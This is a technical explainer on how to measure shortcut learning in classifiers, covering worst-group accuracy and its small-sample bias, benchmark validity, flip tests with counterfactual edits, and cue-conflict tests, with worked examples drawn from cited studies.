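The worst group is often the smallest, which makes its measured accuracy imprecise. If the true accuracy is a and the group has n test examples, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 100 examples and a score of 57%, the standard error is 5.0 points and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 9.7 points. With 25 examples, the margin is 19 points. Groups that small are common in unbalanced data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examined a diabetes dataset in which almost half the groups had fewer than 25 people.

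The simple margin breaks down near 100%. A model that gets all 100 examples right has an estimated standard error of zero, as though its true accuracy were certain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on small samples. With â as the observed accuracy and z = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

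If the model gets 57 of 100 examples right, this interval runs from 47% to 66%, close to the range the simple margin gives. If it gets all 100 right, the interval runs from 96% to 100%.

Differences in worst-group accuracy between methods can be similar in size to the standard error. In the tuned comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO scored 91.4% (standard error 1.1 points), and a simpler method that samples all groups with equal frequency scored 88.0% (standard error 1.3 points). The 3.4-point difference is about twice its standard error if the two errors are independent. This calculation ignores variation between training runs.

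Taking the minimum biases the estimate downward because it favors groups whose scores are low by chance. If model A's true accuracy is 90% in all four groups and each group has 100 test examples, each score has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of four independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about one standard error below the mean, so the measured worst-group accuracy would average about 87%.

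This bias doesn't cancel when we compare models. C has four groups with a true accuracy of 57%, any of which may come out lowest, so its expected worst-group score with 100 examples per group is about 52%. B has two groups at 57%, so its expected score is about 54%. B would tend to look slightly better than C, although their true worst-group accuracies are equal.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same problem in fairness research. The usual summaries of how far groups differ, such as the highest score minus the lowest, overstate the difference, especially when groups are small. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, doesn't correct this, because resampling adds its own noise and spreads the groups' scores further apart. In one simulation, all 100 groups had 50 examples each and a true accuracy of 80%, so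 the true variance between groups was zero. The ordinary bootstrap interval for that variance excluded zero in all 1,000 repetitions.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the part that sampling error alone would produce, and subtract roughly twice as much within each bootstrap sample. Their corrected intervals contained the true value in 99.7% of the repetitions. This correction doesn't remove the downward bias in the minimum. One way to avoid that bias is to find the worst group on half of the test examples and score that group on the other half. The second score isn't biased downward for the chosen group, but with small groups the chosen group may not be the worst one.

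Larger groups reduce both problems, and they are easy to make when the shortcut is planted. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their validation and test sets for this reason. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, but would have had about 14 with the training proportions. They couldn't do the same for the celebrity photographs because they had no way to make more examples of the rare group.

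### Several shortcuts at once

With two labels and k shortcuts of two values each, there are 2 × 2^k groups, so four shortcuts make 32. Splitting a fixed test set into more groups biases the measured worst-group accuracy further downward. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group and 400 test examples are split evenly among 16 groups, the lowest measured group accuracy will average about 78%.

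Alavi merges the two labels and defines a flip group by which shortcuts disagree with the label. With a background and a watermark as shortcuts, the flip groups are "neither", "background only", "watermark only" and "both". In his simplified linear model, each feature has a strength s, which in one version is the log-odds that the feature agrees with the label in training. By that measure the red square has a strength of about 2.9. The model is right on a flip group exactly when

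$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflicting}} s_j > 0.$$

Suppose the core feature has strength 2 and each shortcut has strength 3. An experimenter then retrains the model on pictures edited to have random backgrounds. The model stops using the background, so the background term drops out of both sums.

| Shortcuts that conflict | Sum before | Sum after removing the background shortcut |
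|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Background only | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Watermark only | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The lowest sum rises from −4 to −1, but the model now fails on "watermark only", which it used to get right because the background helped offset the watermark. Alavi proves that in this linear model removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy but can make individual groups worse, which would explain the trade-off that Li and colleagues saw in UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy in the example is zero before and after, so it doesn't reflect either change.

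Alavi found the same pattern with real photographs, in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as the second shortcut. Ordinary training gave 98.9% accuracy on familiar data and 66.5% in the worst group. Removing the background shortcut raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, but accuracy on "watermark only" fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark shortcut instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy on "background only" fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Removing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

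These figures also show why the minimum can't identify the harmful shortcut. The lowest accuracy, 66.5%, is for the group in which both cues conflict with the right answer. Accuracy is 91.9% when only the background conflicts and 97.3% when only the other cue does, so the background does more damage alone, but most of the loss appears only when both conflict.

A harder case used four shortcuts on pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. The ordinary network scored 99.2% on familiar data and 0.0% in its worst group, but the zero doesn't show how much the network relied on each cue. If the cues are independent, all four conflict with the label in about one training picture in 160,000, and the training set had 8,000 pictures. Group DRO reached only 34.4%, which Alavi attributes to nearly empty groups.

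When Alavi removed one more shortcut, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy were in the direction the simplified theory predicted. The theory also predicted no change for groups whose conflicting shortcuts had all been removed already, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average. Alavi attributes this drop to pictures in which the network misread the animal and had been answering correctly only because of an aligned shortcut.

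He advises researchers to report accuracy for every flip group, which becomes laborious as the number of shortcuts, k, grows, because there are 2^k groups. In the four-shortcut experiment, however, the effects of changing one shortcut at a time in each picture almost exactly predicted the accuracy of groups with several conflicts (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). If this holds elsewhere, k measurements per picture could replace most of the group scores.

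### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that methods that do well on one dataset often don't do well on others. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied settings. This suggests that worst-group accuracy doesn't measure a method's general ability to remove shortcuts.

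Bell and colleagues proposed three tests of a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different worst-group scores. And benchmarks whose difficulty comes from the shortcut to a similar degree should rank methods similarly. To measure that difficulty they train one model normally and another with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group, then compare the two on the worst group's test examples:

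$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{right labels}\mid\text{inputs, reweighted model})}{P(\text{right labels}\mid\text{inputs, ordinary model})}.$$

K is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two models explain the same data. If the reweighted model gives the right label of an example a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary model gives it 0.4, that example favours the reweighted model by log 2. A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. When K is near zero or negative, the group is hard for some other reason, or reweighting failed to help.

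| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ordinary training | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 2.39 | 23.6 points | 13.9 points | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 points | 5.3 points | 0.41 |
| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 points | 10.9 points | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 points | 2.2 points | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations, and the last column shows how fast a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows. ImageNetBG, which measures reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three tests. MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, passes the first two and fails the third. Sagawa and colleagues used MultiNLI as one of the three datasets when they introduced group DRO.

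The confusion between models B and C also arises across a whole benchmark, NICO++. Low worst-group scores there are poor evidence about shortcuts, because K was −0.47 and reweighting made the worst group no easier. Worst-group accuracy averaged 37.8% across methods, which could be mistaken for a sign of severe shortcut use.

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark with the closest K. This worked slightly better than choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. On photographs of household objects from around the world, worst-group accuracy was 59.3% instead of 58.7%. The third test also uses few comparisons, since each benchmark can be checked for agreement with only a handful of others, and K values from image and text models aren't comparable.

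Salaudeen and colleagues, who later reached a similar conclusion in their work on misspecified benchmarks, suggest building future benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which features occur together. However, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses NICO++ as one of its three main tests of robustness to spurious correlations. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% for deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer. The same method came second-worst on NICO++ in the results Bell and colleagues analysed, where the average was 37.8%. This gap suggests that the two NICO++ evaluations were set up very differently.

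## Flip tests: changing only the shortcut

A flip test can reveal model D's use of the square, which comparing group accuracies can't. The experimenter takes an input, changes only the shortcut, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. If the model answers "cow" without the red square and "sheep" with it, the square must have caused the change, since the pictures are otherwise identical.

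Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the ideal that such tests check. Let X(s) be the input as it would have been with shortcut value s and everything else left alone. A model f is counterfactually invariant to the shortcut if

$$f(X(s)) = f(X(s')) \quad \text{for all values } s \text{ and } s'.$$

Models A and C meet this condition, and B and D don't.

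### The flip rate and its direction

The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the model breaks this rule. If x₁ to x_N are the inputs and x̃ᵢ is input xᵢ with its shortcut changed, then

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq f(\tilde{x}_i)\big],$$

where **1**[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Its complement, 1 − F, is the counterfactual consistency, the share of answers that stay the same. Neither score requires the right answers, so an experimenter can compute both on unlabelled inputs.

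A flip can go toward or away from the answer the shortcut now indicates. If the experimenter adds the square, which indicates "sheep", and the answer changes from "cow" to "sheep", the flip is toward the shortcut. The signed flip rate is t − w, where t is the share of inputs that flip toward the shortcut and w is the share that flip away from it.

| Model | Flip rate (F) | Consistency | Toward the shortcut (t) | Away from it (w) | Signed flip rate (t − w) |
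|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| C | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| D | 40% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

With two classes, F = t + w. If an input flips toward the shortcut, the model classifies its aligned version correctly and its conflicting version incorrectly. If it flips away, the reverse is true. So if the aligned and conflicting examples are two versions of the same inputs, t − w equals a − c, the difference in accuracy that the accuracy gap is based on. The flip rate can't be smaller than that difference. The two are equal for model B, while for model D the difference is zero and the flip rate is 40%.

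*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) makes a similar distinction for edits that *should* change the answer because they make a harmful example harmless. It reports the share of pairs where the model gives two different answers and the share where both answers are right. The difference between these is the share where the answers differ but are both wrong. A model that reacts to some surface trigger could score well on only the first measure.

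Veitch and colleagues point out that ordinary data never contain both versions of an input, and they derive a weaker condition that can be tested on such data. In tasks where the label affects the input, as the kind of animal affects how a photograph looks, an invariant model's answers must be independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. A model can meet this condition without being invariant. Model D meets it, labeling 77% of sheep correctly both with and without the square, but adding or removing the square still changes its answer on 40% of inputs.

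### Influence too weak to change the answer

A shortcut can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. To measure this, the experimenter averages the change in probability:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[P(\text{class the shortcut indicates} \mid \text{shortcut present}) - P(\text{same class} \mid \text{shortcut absent})\big].$$

In this invented example, a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. An experimenter has planted a token in the training data that usually accompanies positive reviews. The table gives the classifier's probability of "positive" for four reviews.

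| Review | With token | Without token | Change | Change in log-odds | Answer flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 7 points | 1.28 | no |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.98 | no |
| 3 | 55% | 35% | 20 points | 0.82 | yes |
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 18 points | 1.15 | no |

The flip rate is 25%, and the average change in probability is about 16 points. The token affected all four reviews, but it changed the answer only for the one where the classifier was already close to its decision threshold. Positive and negative changes can cancel in Δ, as they do for model D, so some researchers average the absolute changes instead.

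The log-odds column ranks the reviews differently. Review 1 has the smallest change in probability but the largest in log-odds, because near 100% a small change in probability is a large change in log-odds. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports both flip rates and log-odds shifts for language models given a question with a claim added. A later section covers this kind of test.

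The flip rate also depends on how clear the test inputs are. For a classifier that combines the evidence about sheep and cows optimally, the presence or absence of the square shifts the odds by a factor of 19, so adding or removing it flips the answer only when the odds from the animal alone are closer than 19 to 1. This classifier could have a flip rate near zero on sharp photographs and near 100% on very blurred ones, even though changing the square would shift its log-odds by the same amount on both.

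### Testing only correctly answered inputs

Some researchers test only inputs that the model answered correctly before the edit. This changes the flip rate even though the model is the same. On a balanced test set, model B gets 77% of inputs right, including 20% where it follows the shortcut and the shortcut happens to be right. Of the inputs it gets right, only those 20% will flip, so the flip rate is 20/77, or 26%, instead of 40% across all inputs. The restriction leaves out another 20% of inputs, where B's answer is wrong at first and would flip to the right one.

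With alignment rate q, model B's flip rate among correctly answered inputs is

$$\frac{0.40q}{0.57+0.40q}.$$

With the restriction, the score is 41% if every test example is aligned, 26% if the test set is balanced and zero if every example conflicts. It therefore depends on the mix of aligned and conflicting examples, whereas the full flip rate doesn't for these models.

Mohammad and Younis (2026) note in *HullProbe* that a training method can change which inputs qualify for the test as well as how much the model relies on the cue, which complicates comparisons between methods. They compared each pair of ship classifiers on images that both had classified correctly. They then repeated the comparison on a fixed set of 104 images using changes in probability, which don't require the first answer to be right. The same methods reduced reliance in both analyses, so differences in which images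 qualified probably didn't explain the result.

### Why a planted shortcut makes the edit easier

An experimenter who pasted the square into a picture can also leave it out, so the two versions are identical everywhere else. The main precaution is to keep the square away from the animal, because a square that covers a hoof also removes part of the core feature.

With natural shortcuts, it may be unclear what "everything else" includes. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and changing the review's sentiment changes the prediction. But enthusiastic customers may also write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. Removing the enthusiasm while keeping the detail is therefore a different test from rewriting the review as a less enthusiastic customer would have written it. The red square avoids this problem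 because changing it doesn't change the animal.

The other difficulty is making the edit at all. If nobody has the code to remove a cue, a generator has to produce the second version, and its mistakes affect the score:

- The edit may leave traces of the shortcut. If it fails completely on a quarter of inputs, model B's flip rate falls from 40% to 30%.
- It may damage the core feature. If it changes how a model reads the animal in 10% of pictures, model A's flip rate rises from zero to 10% and model B's from 40% to 46%.
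- It may produce an unnatural image, such as one with a smear where the square used to be. A model can react to the smear, and the flip rate will count this as reliance on the square.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) separates ordinary flips from verified ones. A flip is verified only if a second reading of the edited image shows that the intended component moved in the requested direction. This guards against failed edits, but the edit could still have caused a verified flip by damaging another part of the image.

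### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used a diffusion model to edit shortcuts that are hard to remove by hand. For example, a classifier might use a pacemaker in a chest X-ray to predict an enlarged heart. A diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. To edit an X-ray, it adds some noise to the original and then removes it, while a separate classifier steers the result toward "no pacemaker". A mask confines the changes to a small region.

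To check the method, they trained classifiers on three sets of X-rays, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker. The 50% set was balanced, so its classifier serves as a clean twin. The table shows how the predicted probability of an enlarged heart changed after the edits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Enlarged-heart patients with a pacemaker in training | Average absolute change | Average change after removing a pacemaker | Average change after adding one |
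|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The classifiers trained on more skewed data reacted more strongly, as expected. But the absolute change for the clean twin was 0.12, a third of the highest value, even though its signed changes averaged close to zero because the edits raised some predictions and lowered others. The twin could be responding inconsistently to pacemakers, as model D does to the square, or to side effects of the editing. Without the twin, someone could easily mistake 0.12 for moderate reliance.

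The side effects of editing are easier to see in another of their experiments, where a classifier predicted age from photographs of faces and the shortcut was a smile. For the model trained on balanced data, removing a smile lowered the probability of the target age class by 0.09 on average, and adding one lowered it by 0.04. If the model were responding only to the smile, the two edits should move the probability in opposite directions. If adding and removing a smile have equal and opposite effects, and editing has the same side effect both times, then the side effect is the average of the two drops, 0.065, and the smile changes the probability by only 0.025 in each direction.

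Weng and colleagues report several causes of bad edits. The steering stops once the separate classifier accepts the image, even if the change wouldn't convince a human. The generator may also have learned the same spurious correlation as the model under test, and so may alter signs of the disease when it removes the pacemaker. To reduce this risk in the medical images, they trained the steering classifier only on patients with the disease.

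### Rewriting a sentence without its cue

Single words in a text can be swapped exactly, but removing a cue while preserving the meaning often requires rewriting. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, negation words such as "never" in the second sentence are associated with contradiction. A language model rewrote examples to remove the negation without changing the relation between the sentences. A program then checked that the negation words were gone, and a second language model checked that the relation was unchanged.

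Removing negation lowered the predicted probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average. Very different flip rates could produce this average. The probability might have dropped about eight points on every example without flipping any prediction, or it might have dropped from near certainty to near zero on one example in twelve or thirteen.

A change of this size could also come from faulty rewriting. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten sentence pairs, covering ten cues, and by a strict count five no longer had the original relation. If 10% of the rewritten pairs had stopped being contradictions, a perfect model that did not use negation as a cue would lower its average probability of "contradiction" by about ten points. But all five pairs were borderline, and by a lenient count none of the relations had changed.

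Comparing two networks on the same rewritten sentences gives better evidence. For three of the other cues linked to contradiction, BERT's predictions shifted reliably, but those of the generally more accurate RoBERTa didn't. If the rewriting had changed the meaning, RoBERTa's predictions should have shifted too. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary negation, where both networks' predictions shifted.

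In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) estimated how many flips happen simply because the text was edited. They asked 11 language models for decisions on short case descriptions, then swapped a name, a credential or a phrasing. On average, name swaps flipped 2.2% of decisions, credential swaps 5.8% and phrasing swaps 5.0%. But harmless edits, such as changing punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym, also flipped about 5%. Only credential swaps exceeded this noise on average, and only slightly, although in finance they flipped 22.6% of decisions. Using one noise figure for all the models is crude, since three of them flipped on less than 1.5% of all the swaps. Measuring the noise separately for each model would be better.

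The swapped cues may also be relevant to the task. An investor might reasonably trust a professional analyst more than an anonymous blog. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they asked language models to predict whether people from different demographic groups would believe a claim. They selected claims that the groups had judged alike, so that group membership carried no information, and then swapped the group. A planted shortcut unrelated to the intended task doesn't require this selection step.

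### The same-class swap as a control

Mohammad and Younis measured both the effect of editing and the effect of the cue on the same model and images. They studied a network that sorts photographs of ships into 26 types with 77.6% accuracy. Nobody had planted a shortcut in these photographs. They wanted to know how much the network relied on the hull, which looks broadly similar across many types, compared with the superstructure above it, such as a bulk carrier's cranes.

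Their procedure, HullProbe, divides each ship into hull and superstructure, then divides each of these lengthwise into three parts, giving six cells. To swap a cell, the program takes the corresponding cell from another ship, the donor, stretches it to fit and pastes it inside the original outline. It then fills any gaps. The main donors are ships of a different type from the original but with similar proportions.

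Each cell can come from the original or the donor, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and the researchers tested all of them. Let z record which cells come from donor d, and let F_d(z) record whether the network still names the original ship's type. The influence of cell p is the probability that swapping it changes F_d, averaged over donors and over all arrangements of the other five cells:

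$$\mathrm{Inf}_p = \mathbb{E}_d\,\Pr_z\big[F_d(z) \neq F_d(z \oplus e_p)\big].$$

Here z ⊕ e_p is the arrangement z with only cell p switched. Unlike the ordinary flip rate, this score doesn't count a change from one wrong type to another.

A pasted cell can mislead the network because of visible seams or distorted shapes, whatever type of ship it came from. Mohammad and Younis therefore repeated the procedure with donors of the *same* type as the original. These swaps involve the same cutting and pasting but leave the type unchanged. Subtracting their influence gives the corrected score:

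$$\mathrm{Inf}_p^{\text{corrected}} = \mathrm{Inf}_p^{\text{different type}} - \mathrm{Inf}_p^{\text{same type}}.$$

| Cell | Donor of a different type | Donor of the same type | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, forward | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Hull, aft | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure, forward | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
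| Superstructure, aft | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The correction removed about two thirds of the apparent influence, which had come partly from the pasting and partly from ordinary differences between ships of the same type. The hull cells account for 0.165 of the total corrected influence of 0.355, or 46% (95% interval 41% to 52%). Their share would have been 45% without the correction, so the correction changed the estimated size of the influence much more than its division between hull and superstructure.

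The subtraction assumes that both kinds of swap cause equally severe artifacts. To test this, Mohammad and Younis used donors chosen without regard to their proportions, which made the composites worse. The hull's corrected share hardly changed, at 52% compared with 51% on the same 61 ships. This is reassuring about the share but less so about the size of the influence. A hull of a different type may also clash with the superstructure in a way that a same-type hull doesn't, and the control can't remove that effect.

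The correction may also subtract too much. If the seams alone would make the network stop predicting a ship's correct type, and the foreign hull alone would too, that ship counts in both conditions and cancels out in the subtraction. The corrected average of 0.06 could then be an underestimate.

Mohammad and Younis also looked for the smallest number of swapped cells that could make the network stop predicting the correct type. For 44% of ships, swapping in one cell from at least one donor was enough. This worst-case score rises as the experimenter tries more donors. On a common set of ships, it rose from 45% with four donors to 52% with eight. Average influence is therefore easier to compare between studies. In separate tests with planted shortcuts, their flip rates closely tracked worst-group accuracy.

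### Sensitivity is not sufficiency

To test how often the hull determines the network's answer, Mohammad and Younis gave ships a complete hull from another type while keeping their own superstructure. In 476 such conflicts, the network named the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type 4.8% of the time, and a third type the remaining 22%. The hull determined the answer much less often than its 46% share might suggest.

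The 46% is a share of the network's total sensitivity to part swaps, which could be large or small, while the 4.8% is a share of images. The network is sensitive to the hull if changing the hull can change whether the network's prediction is correct, and the hull is sufficient if it can make the network predict the hull's own type. A hull from another type can weaken the evidence for the right type without providing enough evidence for its own, so the network may predict a third type.

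The hull's influence score also averages over arrangements in which some of the superstructure already comes from the donor. With less of the original superstructure left, changing the hull can more easily change the decision. In the direct conflicts, the superstructure was intact and usually determined the decision.

Still, when the network abandoned the right type, it chose the hull's type about 18% of the time, compared with the 4% expected if its errors were spread evenly over the other 25 types. Part of this excess may come from the choice of donors, since ships with similar proportions are probably easier to confuse. A task with only two classes has no third outcome, so any wrong answer in a conflict is the one the shortcut indicates, whether or not the shortcut caused the error.

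## Pitting the shortcut against the intended feature

A conflict test uses inputs on which the shortcut points to one class and the core feature to another, and measures how often the model predicts the shortcut's class. Unlike a flip test, it needs only one version of each input, so it also works on unedited examples.

### Counting the answers that follow the shortcut

Let s(x) be the class that the shortcut in input x indicates. The conflict share is

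$$P\big(f(x)=s(x) \mid s(x)\neq y\big).$$

With two classes, this is just the error rate on conflicting inputs.

| Model | Conflict share (1 − c) | Error rate on aligned inputs (1 − a) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| B | 43% | 3% | 40 points |
| C | 43% | 43% | 0 points |
| D | 23% | 23% | 0 points |

Models B and C both give the shortcut's answer 43% of the time, although C ignores the square. The square indicates "sheep", so when C mistakes a cow with a square for a sheep, it gives the shortcut's answer by coincidence.

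One repair is to subtract the error rate on aligned inputs, where following the shortcut can't cause a mistake. This separates B from C, but the result is a − c again, so with two classes the repaired test adds no information to the group accuracies. Like them, it also misses model D.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a comparison of this kind to decide which cues to rewrite sentences for. For a cue linked to "contradiction", such as "never", they take training examples that contain the cue but have a different label, and measure how often the model answers "contradiction". They compare this with the rate on examples without the cue, and drop the cue if the first rate isn't significantly higher. They use the comparison only as a screen, because natural sentences with and without the cue may differ in other ways.

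Some results are so extreme that they don't need correcting for ordinary errors. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews in which planted actor names indicated the label. When 1% of the training data contained the shortcut, the model misclassified every review whose planted name indicated the wrong label. Ordinary errors can't explain this, since models trained with fewer planted names averaged 77% accuracy.

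The other repair is to use more than two classes, so that a model that makes an ordinary mistake can give a wrong answer other than the one the shortcut predicts. If B and C had ten classes and spread their ordinary mistakes evenly over the nine wrong ones, B's conflict share would be about 40% and C's about 5%.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, ran such a test on handwritten digits drawn in ten textures. They kept the backbones fixed, trained only a simple classifier on top, and varied how often the texture matched the digit in its training data. The next table gives averages over ten kinds of image features, and its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

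| Alignment rate in training (p) | Right digit | Texture's digit | Any other digit | Average for each other digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58.9% | 5.1% | 36.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.50 | 50.5% | 17.4% | 32.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 30.4% | 3.8% |
| 1.00 | 0.5% | 97.5% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

With ten classes, p = 0.10 means the texture carries no information about the digit. The classifier trained on those data misclassified 41% of the conflicting digits, but it predicted the texture's digit hardly more often than any other wrong digit. The classifier trained at p = 0.75 predicted the texture's digit about eight times as often.

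Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on small photographs overlaid with a texture. At p = 0.10, these networks were an actual example of model C. They classified only 30.5% of conflicting photographs correctly, but they gave the texture's class 6.8% of the time, slightly less than the 7.8% average for the other wrong classes. At p = 0.75, they gave the texture's class 74.7% of the time.

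Ordinary mistakes often aren't spread evenly across the wrong classes. A network confuses cats with dogs more readily than with lorries, for example. This makes a clean twin's conflict share a safer baseline than the rate at which the model picks the other wrong classes. Combining the columns into one score can also mislead. Park and colleagues report a summary score that adds the error rate on conflicting inputs, the conflict share and a measure of miscalibrated confidence, though they don't base their conclusions on it. The score is 0.67 for the digit classifier trained at p = 0.10, which had no shortcut to learn.

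### Winning a conflict and relying on a feature

The best-known conflict test concerns natural cues. Geirhos and others made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, to find out which of the two a network follows. The usual score is the shape bias,

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. The formula leaves out all other answers, which throws away the advantage of having many classes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model matching the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. A rising score may mean only that the model has become worse at recognising textures.

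The score also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. The networks choose among 1,000 classes, but the benchmark considers only a preselected few. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" isn't on the list, the benchmark records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that a group of standard networks matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21% when all classes counted. With the restricted list, the figures for the same networks and images were 20% and 30%. From these averages, the shape bias would be 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted list.

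Both cues must also be recognizable, and in some of the benchmark's images they aren't. A keyboard filled with elephant skin, for example, hardly looks like a keyboard. If the network classifies that image by texture, we can infer little about what it would do with a clear keyboard. Planting the shortcut doesn't remove this difficulty, because the experimenter still has to choose how large or opaque to make it.

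Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to inferring reliance from cue conflicts. They argue that a cue may win a conflict because it is conspicuous, and that a model may depend heavily on a feature that loses. In the benchmark's images, texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more area than the shape. They therefore suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture with a filter, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

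However, the two treatments weren't equally strong. By the paper's measures, smoothing at nearly the same setting left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling left about 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. The result is still hard to reconcile with a network that depends mostly on texture, since the network lost only a fifth of its accuracy when smoothing removed about half the texture.

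### Showing one feature at a time

Experimenters who planted the shortcut can also show the model each feature alone. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a dataset for this from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They pasted each garment onto a photograph and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

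After training, they tested the networks on two kinds of stripped-down image. The core-only images show the garment on a uniform background in the dataset's average colour. The shortcut-only images show just the patch, the background or the tint, and an answer counts as correct if it is the class the shortcut indicates. The score, called foreground preference, is the difference between the two accuracies:

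$$\Phi = A_{\text{core only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}.$$

A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way was more accurate on the patch alone than on the garment alone at every alignment rate, even 50%. With backgrounds and tints, by contrast, the model was generally more accurate on the garment at 50%, the two accuracies were closer at 80%, and the shortcut tended to dominate at 95%.

High accuracy on shortcut-only images shows that the network has learned which class each cue goes with and that the cue alone can determine its answer, but not that the cue does so when the core feature is also present. At p = 0.75, Park and colleagues' classifiers gave the texture's class on 48% of photographs in which the object was barely visible, but on only 29% of those in which a visible object conflicted with the texture.

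Low accuracy on core-only images is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the network wasn't trained on garments against plain backgrounds. Training on such images can also raise the score. Dembinsky and colleagues compared training methods meant to direct a network's attention to the garment. The method that most reliably improved foreground preference adds garments on the average background to the training set. The core-only test uses the same kind of image, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with these images. Accuracy also rose on complete images with randomly assigned shortcuts, which is independent evidence that the method reduced reliance on the patch and on strongly correlated backgrounds.

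Stripped-down images can rank classifiers in the opposite order from conflict images. Park and colleagues trained some classifiers on degraded photographs and others on clear ones, with a perfectly predictive texture in both cases. The classifiers trained on degraded photographs followed the texture less often than the others when it conflicted with the object (77% against 86%), but more often when the object was barely visible (98% against 84%). The images in the second test were blurred and low in contrast, which may have made them more familiar to these classifiers.

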